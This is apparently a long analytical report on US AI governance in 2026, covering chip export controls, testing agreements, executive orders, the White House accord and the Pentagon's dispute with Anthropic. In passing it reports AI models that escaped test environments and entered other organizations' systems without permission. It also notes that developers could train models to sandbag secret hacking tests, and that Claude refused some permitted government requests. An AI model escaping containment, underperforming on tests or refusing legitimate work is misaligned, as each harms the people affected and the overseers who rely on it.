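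The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The National Security Council coordinates security policy for the president, and its involvement suggests that chip exports had become too important to leave to the bureau. It may equally mean that the White House had lost confidence in the bureau after a year of criticism over diverted chips. The press release calls the products "super intelligence chips", but the restrictions depend on computing scores, as they did in 2022.

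The rule seems to have quickly affected at least one Chinese developer. Within days, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That is the company's guess about a worst case, a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot might find licensed suppliers, use H200s inside China, or rent amounts below the threshold.

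### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December Congress was close to writing some of the limits into law. In July, members had added three bills to the annual defense bill, over objections from Beijing described in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

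The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check the location of exported chips. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

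Much of this legislation is aimed at the president as well as at China. The government already refused to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the president could quickly change that policy and had twice approved sales of weaker chips in return for money. The Overwatch Act would take away that freedom for a year and a half. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain. The early texts describe the state as a single actor with one view of its interests, but in 2026 Congress and the White House disagreed over how tightly to restrict chip sales.

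### Smuggling and shell companies

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure would be enough for nearly five clusters the size of the one on which DeepSeek trained V3. A range this wide means the government could not say whether its main restriction was mostly working or failing badly.

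The scandal that drove the December hearings concerned Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. According to McGuire, it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, weeks after the government banned sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere and four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no license to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline putting the Nvidia chip sales to China in the affair at more than $7 billion.

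Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies reportedly kept supplying it with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold to. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. Even after the November rule, American law does not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States.

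Some of what people call smuggling may have been legal. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. He said this broke export rules. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Buying the servers would have required a license, but before November the rules did not bar a Thai data center from renting out chips it had obtained lawfully. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule's assertions about the legality of such earlier arrangements are contestable.

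### The gap between American and Chinese models

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within days. A week later, the British and American government testing institutes published an assessment of its hacking skills, summarized in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten tries, while the best American models did so six or seven times. On 41 tasks that required turning a flaw in a web browser's engine into a working attack, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

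K3 was clearly behind the American models, at least in hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers would get. Broader measures also show a gap, though a fairly short one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025.

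It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from chip controls. American companies also have more money, and Chinese ones have found other ways to catch up. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built K3 partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. If that's right, K3's performance is less evidence of what China can do with few chips than of how much it can copy. The causes of the delays reported in November are also hard to separate. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and The Business Times lists the chip rule as a possible cause of further delay.

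The clearest sign that chips were scarce came within four days of K3's release, when Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). American companies run short of chips too, so export controls may not have caused the shortage, but Moonshot had fewer ways to get more chips.

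Publishing the weights partly solves that problem for a company in Moonshot's position, because customers can run the model on their own chips, including American chips in countries that can buy them freely. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American companies such as Meta pioneered such releases and that Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in them. The controls may have encouraged the practice, since a developer that can't serve millions of users itself loses less by giving its model away.

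## US executive orders, testing institutes and voluntary agreements

The US government has relied mostly on executive orders, which a later president can cancel, and on agreements that companies can decline to sign, to learn what American laboratories are training and to gain a say over when they release models at home. Chip export controls give officials very little information about that training and no say over domestic releases.

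The earliest documents placed no requirements on AI companies. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, give researchers more access to government data and computing power, and help write technical standards. It also called for a plan to protect the American lead in AI from foreign rivals.

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The fifteen-member commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. It did not propose that the government license AI companies or take them over, perhaps partly because several members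 worked for large technology companies.

### The 2023 reporting duty

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which for the first time required AI companies to tell the government about models they were still building. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, who held the model's weights, and how it was protecting both from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

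An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so the duty targeted the next generation of models.

The order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use the act on AI unless there was much more alarm about security. Less than three years later, the act became the first law the government used to compel the leading American laboratories to do anything.

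Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to keep industry supplying the military, not to require ongoing reports on civilian software. A defender could answer that officials need to know what the AI industry has before they can judge whether it could meet defense needs. No court settled whether the act authorized the reporting requirement.

The order required companies to report to officials but did not let officials intervene. A company could have reported that its model gave good instructions for making nerve gas, then released the model the next day without violating the reporting duty. The order therefore partly supports the prediction that governments would seek control of advanced AI.

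The duty also didn't last. In January 2024 the White House said it had begun to compel reports, and that September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked the order on his first day, according to Mondaq. The president's power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, not Biden's order, so a later president could use it again while the act remains in force.

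### The National Security Memorandum of 2024

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that told federal agencies to adopt AI faster, help protect AI companies from foreign spies, and arrange to test the most capable models. The Commerce Department's new testing institute would be the companies' main contact. The NSA would run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only with the developers' consent.

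Trump's January 2025 orders revoked Executive Order 14110 but did not mention the memorandum, and much of the memorandum's division of labor survived. In 2026 the Commerce Department's institute was still the companies' main point of contact, and the NSA had a larger role in testing models for hacking ability than Biden had given it.

### The testing institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate companies, so the institute had to ask them for access to their models. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies.

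In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The center nevertheless became more focused on national security than before. Its new instructions were to concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign models for hidden back doors, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The voluntary agreements stayed, though MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

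In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Companies often gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could measure the models' capabilities, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Officials had much better access than under Biden's reporting duty, because they could try a model themselves instead of reading the company's account of it. But the center could only recommend changes, and a company that disliked the results could still release the model.

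The center also tests models from companies that have no reason to cooperate. In July 2026, it and Britain jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found the Chinese model clearly behind the best American ones at hacking. The two governments needed no agreement with Moonshot because the model was already public. Officials can use such tests to see how far ahead American companies are, which helps in judging the chip controls, but the tests give them no power over any company.

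### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, changed the administration's view of how closely to engage with the companies. If so, the two models changed policy more in two months than the 2021 commission's report had in five years, much as Sputnik did in Dafoe's example.

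The Trump administration invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein blamed the postponement on a few last-minute calls and pointed out that the draft order had disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry.

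Trump signed the order after all on June 2, as Executive Order 14409. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The calls seem to have delayed the order by a couple of weeks at most and led to hardly any changes, perhaps because the draft's demands were already so modest.

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

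1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can fix their own weaknesses.

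Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Some accounts instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency in charge. NIST, the center's parent agency, had only an advisory role, through the Commerce Department. The NSA's role is good evidence that the government was treating advanced AI as a security matter, since an intelligence agency now decided which commercial models were important enough to review.

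Officials finished the detailed framework in August and went over it with the companies on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it defines neither clearly. Only a limited number of employees may use a model during the review, and the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

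The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights, as with the withdrawn diffusion rule. The leading American companies are unlikely to do that with their best models, because they make money by keeping them closed. The exemption matters more for companies that already publish their weights.

Companies outside the meetings did not know what the rules were. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) listed the thresholds, the models covered and the identity of the trusted partners among the unknowns. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them and a foreign government could learn what worries American officials. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines or the criteria for choosing partners. Conner (2026)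 reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released the framework as of mid-October.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name doesn't indicate whether officials thought AI far beyond human ability was close.

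The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In response, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

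- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
- A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

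Large companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, but financial auditors work to published standards, and a company that lies to them can end up in court. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI. Until they have some, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but has little basis for judging whether those rules are good enough.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of the four layers requires a government agency to take part. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump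 on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility thanks to the president's leadership.

The Biden White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to protect unreleased weights. The accord is more specific about who inside a company should check whom, and it puts a board committee in charge, which makes it harder for executives to claim later that they weren't told about a problem. But it gives the government hardly any more power over the companies than the 2023 promises did.

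Public promises can indirectly have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a company that advertised independent audits and never held them. Such a case would punish the false advertising but would not establish a duty to hold audits.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils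 AI task force*, however, reports that Ferguson leads it alongside Clayton.

The task force is meant to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its members run agencies with considerable powers, including antitrust enforcement, investment screening and defense contracting. But the announcement gave the task force itself no legal authority over private companies, which a president can't grant by announcement alone.

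*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents. Counted from mid-October, the 120 days end in February 2027. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its tone was much harsher than the accord's, but no statute backs the reporting demand, so compliance depends on what companies think officials might do to them.

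*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that most American stockbrokers have to join. That body writes rules, fines its members and can expel them from the business. An AI body with the same powers would be a big step toward government control, but only Congress could make membership compulsory. If companies could leave at will, the body would add little to the accord.

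### Whether companies had to submit to testing

By early December 2026, the law did not require government testing before release, but in practice the few companies building the most capable closed models were expected to take part. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory license or approval before release.

Events that summer cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licenses for two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had asked for the limited release, and chief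 executive Sam Altman as calling it "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

Using export law probably did not legally contradict the June order, although the article calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer applies only to what its own section authorizes, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export licensing. Developers who had read the order as a promise that the government would not block releases could still feel misled.

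The table compares the main federal measures.

| Measure | What it asked of companies | Legally binding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Institute agreements (from 2024) | Let government testers use models before and after release | No law requires a company to sign | Renegotiated, extended to five companies by May 2026 |
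| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Offer the most capable closed models for review before release | No | Framework finished in August, unpublished as of mid-October |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | Signed by six companies |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Report incidents | No statute behind it | Working to a 120-day clock |

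Biden's executive order, the one binding measure, never allowed officials to delay a release. A request under a voluntary program delayed GPT-5.6 by twelve days. Counting only binding rules would therefore understate how much influence the government had gained by 2026 and overstate the importance of Biden's order.

The strongest legal duties on frontier developers were in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as Biden's order. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but not to let officials test their models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the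 country and abroad. However, the early predictions concerned governments that, unlike California's, have an army and an intelligence service.

### State power or its absence?

Commentators disagreed about how much control these arrangements gave the government. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that the president had assumed control over the release of frontier models without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view in June, calling the program a de facto involuntary approval system. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the significant institutions it created.

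Others thought the government was declining to regulate. Basu wrote that, with the accord, Washington responded to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far by letting the industry regulate itself. Representative Don Beyer, a co-chairman of the congressional AI caucus, objected to what the June order still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

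How much the voluntary agreements show about state power depends on what the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, when they had little reason to fear punishment for refusing, and Anthropic has long argued for more oversight. If a company wants to be tested, its consent is no evidence of state power. The GPT-5.6 launch is more informative because OpenAI had planned an open release and plainly did not want to change it. Even so, twelve days is a small concession for good relations with a government that is also a customer. OpenAI's compliance shows that officials could affect the timing of a release, but not that they could have made the company redesign the model or abandon it.

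In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be unwilling to let Britain's testing institute examine new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, and had now dropped the request. If the report is right, US officials cut off an allied government's access to unreleased models from two leading AI companies, and then restored it, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

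The industry also influenced the government. It got the May signing postponed, and the accord calls for companies to audit themselves. But the delayed order took effect almost unchanged, and neither the order nor the accord stopped officials from making further requests. The companies were more successful at avoiding legal duties than at keeping officials out of their release plans.

The critics' strongest point is that the present arrangement leaves so much to officials' discretion that a company can't tell in advance what will satisfy them or prove that they treated a competitor better. A licensing law would bind the government as well as the companies, with published criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal. The Center for American Progress worried about a hypothetical case in which a president delays one company's model while approving a rival's. There is no public evidence that this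 has happened, but the secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect.

This kind of influence is also easy to lose. It works only while companies believe that officials are willing to hurt them, and a company with enough money and good lawyers might test that. A new president could also drop the system without repealing anything. The early writers mostly imagined a state with settled legal powers over AI companies. By late 2026, the US government instead relied on companies' habit of consulting it, backed by one recent use of force. This partly meets the control claim and fits Leung's expectation that the state would improve its own access to what companies make.

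Trump's remarks on the day he signed the accord were consistent with this arrangement. Basu reported that he vowed that morning not to "stifle" AI, and Mascellino reported that he later told reporters AI companies should police themselves. By then his administration had asked OpenAI to hold back a model. A president who prefers to make requests of a few executives can praise self-policing and still influence what they release, and he has more freedom to decide case by case than he would have under a statute.

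## Two confrontations in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic

Twice in 2026 the US government used its legal powers against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of the models, and when the company refused, officials declared it a risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department required licenses before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. These are the most direct tests so far of the prediction that governments would seek control of advanced AI, because in both cases officials did more than make requests.

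### The contract and its two exclusions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public record of how the relationship broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

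Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contract terms.

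During talks in the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of the company's own list of restrictions. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar language in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered little protection.

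The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who should decide. Hegseth did not want a supplier to hold a veto over military operations, even one it might never use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

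### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's worries understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

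The second threat is close to what the early writers had in mind. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine why anyone would use the act's priority orders on AI software, but five years later Hegseth, a cabinet member, threatened to use the act on such software. He never carried out the threat, so no court decided whether the law allowed it.

The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treated it as indispensable. A defender of the threats could reply that a supplier the military needs but does not trust is the most worrying kind. But that would be a reason for the department to find a replacement, which Amodei was offering to help it do.

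Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a radical left company on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred even a bootmaker that supplied the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

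OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Federal agencies, including the State Department, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, soon began ending their use of Claude.

On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws. The older one, a defense procurement law that Congress drafted in 2010, covers suppliers to national security computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Neither law authorized the wider boycott, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute did.

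### Two courts, two first answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its challenges to the action under the older law, the president's ban and the boycott went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier.

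On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued, without considering whether the designation was lawful. They thought Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but that suspending the designation would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They also noted some evidence that the dispute had helped Anthropic's business, since Amodei had told employees that Claude was second in the app store.

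When Anthropic requested the suspension in March, it pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This weakens the claim of urgency, though a department that has built a system into its work can reasonably need time to remove it.

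In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. They said contractors could keep using Claude on work for anyone other than the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they also said that the designation under the older law did not stop a contractor from using Claude as an ordinary tool to write software for a national security system. If Claude were dangerous enough to justify a national security designation, it would seem too dangerous to write that code. Perhaps the lawyers were narrowing the ban so that they could defend it.

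### The August judgment

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated its right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond, gone beyond what the procurement law allowed, and acted arbitrarily. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

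Much of the evidence on motive came from the government's files. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The department's rules required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not say which.

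Michael's technical argument was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government then dropped that argument and said the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left distrust of the company as its only reason to treat Anthropic differently.

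Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. The government argued that these contacts showed it had never cared about the company's speech. Lin thought they showed that officials would have been happy to sign a contract quietly after punishing Anthropic in public.

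Lin's judgment is most convincing on the breadth of the measures. If the worry was that a model might fail in battle, the Pentagon could have stopped buying it. That worry cannot explain why a housing finance regulator had to give up Claude. The judgment is less convincing on whether officials were punishing speech or a refusal to sign. Hegseth tied his threat on February 24 to a contract term and a deadline, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by agreeing. Lin had an answer to this, because the government's lawyers later said they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. But they made this argument months afterward, and it may be weak evidence of what Hegseth was thinking in February.

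### The government's case and the September ruling

The government had better arguments than Michael's memorandum suggested. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to check as it would a physical component. The buyer therefore has to trust the developer, whose training shapes what the model will and will not do. Testing helps, but it can't cover every situation that might come up in a war.

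Officials could also point to incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. None of these incidents was sabotage, but a general might reasonably prefer a supplier that had never questioned a contractor about a military operation.

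Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. His concern about supplier control is sensible and would justify canceling the contract, but not the rest of what Trump and Hegseth did.

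At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust were reason enough to exclude Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In September, after Lin's judgment, the Pentagon pointed out that one designation was still in force. The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld that designation on September 25, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

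The majority relied on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government did not have to show bad intentions. He accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch. But the military can't keep using an old model forever, and Anthropic can decide again with each new one what Claude will refuse.

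Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the opinion, built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than it seems. Lin was right that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model already in use, but Katsas was also right that Anthropic shapes every model before delivery. Any developer has that second kind of influence, though, and on the majority's reading almost any AI company that trains its model to refuse some requests could be a supply-chain risk.

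Henderson made a similar objection. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The judges did not simply split by party. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* noted in April, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson.

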